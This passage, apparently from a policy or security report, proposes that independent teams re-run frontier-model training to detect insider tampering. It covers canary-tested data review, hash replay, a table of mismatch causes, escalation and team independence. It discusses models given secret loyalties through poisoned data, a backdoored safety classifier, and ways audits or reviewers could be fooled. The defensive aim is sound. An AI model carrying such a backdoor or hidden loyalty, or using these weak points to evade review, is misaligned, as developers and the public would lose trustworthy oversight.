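The developer can test the review by planting its own harmful examples, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. The re-runners could add 50 poisoned conversations to the reviewers' copy of the data, which nobody will train on. If the reviewers find 45 of them, the developer can estimate a detection rate of roughly 90% for poison of that kind. If they find only 10, a report of no tampering is weak evidence that the data is clean.

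### What a fresh re-run adds

Even honest runs end with different weights, so the re-runners can compare a fresh re-run with the original only by behaviour, which also varies between honest runs. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, agents trained independently on a small control task chose the same action in new situations 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. Two language models from the same base checkpoint should agree far more often, but nobody has measured how much a frontier model's behaviour varies between runs. The re-runners would therefore need at least two fresh re-runs, to see whether the original differs from them more than they differ from each other. In the earlier example, two re-runs would take 40 units of compute.

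Few developers will do a fresh re-run for every model, but it could be worthwhile when there is a specific suspicion. An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to one politician needs a clean model for comparison, and a fresh re-run provides one. It can also help distinguish tampering from accident. Kwon and colleagues describe how Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions in July 2025. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If a fresh re-run had produced the same habit, forged scores or flipped labels would have been an unlikely cause.

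### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, like the dozens of failures that ByteDance's engineers have traced to faulty chips and software. The re-runners should still begin by copying the log, the saved states and the machines' own records to storage that the original trainers can't change. Otherwise, an insider could destroy evidence during the days spent looking for innocent causes.

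The re-runners next replay the updates in order, comparing hashes after each one, and stop at the first difference. To check the rest of the run, they load the next saved state and continue from there. If the log has hashes only for the saved states, they can narrow the first difference down to the interval between two saved states, but not to a single step.

The re-runners then compare all of the step's inputs: the batch, its order, the learning rate and the random seed. If the inputs match, the difference arose in the computation, and they can work through the possible causes in this order.

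| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training state | Start from an earlier saved state and replay through the same step | The hashes now match |
| Different software version | Look for an upgrade near that step, and replay with the older and newer versions | One version matches |
| Kernel race, where the result depends on which thread finishes first | Repeat the update several times on one machine | The repeats differ from one another |
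| Faulty chip | Repeat the update on several other machines, then on the original chips | The other machines agree with one another, and an original chip gives the logged result |
| Tampering | Find out who had access to the weights, code and machines at that time | Nothing above restores the match, or the records show an unexplained change |

Three causes come first because they are common and quick to test. Testing the original chips takes longer because somebody has to find out which ones the run used and take them out of service.

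An innocent explanation for a mismatch should be accepted only if correcting the fault makes the hashes match. An insider among the original trainers who wanted to hide tampering could claim that the software failed to save a random seed. The re-runners can test this by supplying the seed, and if the hashes still differ, they keep looking for the cause.

If a chip failed only once, tests may never reproduce the error, and the developer then can't tell a rare fault from a small edit. It can still replace the affected training. For supervised fine-tuning, the re-runners can continue their own replay to the end and hand over those weights for deployment. Reinforcement learning takes more work, because every later rollout came from the suspect weights. The developer would have to return to the last matching state and retrain from there with new rollouts. If the mismatch was at step 600 of 1,000,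 this would take about 8 of the 20 units in the earlier example. That is a lot of retraining for what may be one bad chip, but it is easier to defend than releasing a frontier model with an unexplained mismatch in its weights.

Some mismatches should go straight to the security team. If the log records a score of 1 for dozens of answers that praise one politician, and the archived scorer gives each of them 0, neither a race condition nor a rounding error is a plausible explanation.

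### Who is told, and whether release waits

The re-runners should at first report a mismatch only to the security team and to whoever holds the sealed hash outside the company. The original trainers will have to answer technical questions, but they don't need to know which step failed. The outside holder needs to know early because an executive who planted a loyalty in the model could otherwise order the re-runners to drop the matter.

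If the cause looks like tampering, the developer should tell its board and any regulator it has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers give regulators confidential evidence about their defences against insiders, because publishing the details could help an attacker. Publishing details of an open investigation could also help an attacker, so the developer can wait to tell the public until it knows what happened.

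Release should wait until the re-runners have either explained the mismatch or replaced the affected training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every deployment and that someone independently confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. The head of the re-runners could be one of the approvers, so that no executive could approve the release alone.

In the earlier example, a full replay takes about three days on one cluster, so waiting for the result is manageable. Investigating a mismatch could take weeks, and a manager with a launch date will be tempted to accept "probably a faulty chip" as the explanation. The company should therefore decide before training starts how it will handle an unexplained mismatch. For instance, it could go back to the last matching state after ten days without an explanation.

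Internal use should wait too. Companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones, so a secretly loyal model could do its worst damage before any customer sees it. If a mismatch emerges after release, the developer can return to an earlier model that passed its checks. If it has no such model, it can limit what the suspect model may do without human approval and monitor it closely while the investigation continues.

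### Keeping the two teams independent

This assumes that the re-runners report what they find. An insider could bribe or recruit one of them, and a re-runner who already knows the expected hash can report a false match without doing the work. The outside body can make this harder by doing the comparison itself. The re-runners send it their hash after each update, and it tells them only whether the hash is correct. A re-runner who skipped the work would then have no correct hash to send.

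A dishonest trainer could still give a dishonest re-runner the right hashes. The best protection is a second full replay by people neither of them chose. Replaying the updates takes about 4 of the 20 units in the earlier example, so a second replay would add about 4 more. The outside body could also alter a few hashes in its own copy, so that an honest replay appears to fail, and see whether anyone reports the failures. This would expose a team that ignores mismatches, but not a team that hides only the mismatch that matters.

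If the original trainers and the re-runners use the same storage, login system and cluster software, one administrator may be able to change both teams' results without anyone else's cooperation. The re-runners should have their own accounts and administrators, and machines that the original trainers can't access. They will still need the same type of chip and the same library versions to get a bitwise match, so some shared weaknesses will remain.

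The AI tools that help with the review are also shared infrastructure. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier. An insider who did this to the developer's reviewing model could make it ignore the training data they had planted. A previous model from the same company might also have the same loyalty as the one under review. For government users, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying AI systems from several companies and having them check one another's work. A developer may not want to send its training data to a competitor, but it can run another company's open-weight model on its own machines.

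Using a second, independent team makes secrets harder to protect, because that team needs access to the weights, the training data, the reward models and the code. This gives thieves and foreign intelligence services more people to target. Some developers limit such risks by compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only part of the work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for teams that build data filters, but acknowledge that it lowers productivity and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

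The re-runners can divide the work in a similar way. The people who run the replay need to start jobs and see hashes, but they don't need to read the conversations or copy the weights. The people who review the data need to read it, but they can query the model through an interface without holding its weights. A few reviewers have to see all the data, because an attacker may spread poisoned data over several stages. The developer should choose these reviewers from people who have never worked on training the model and log what they open.
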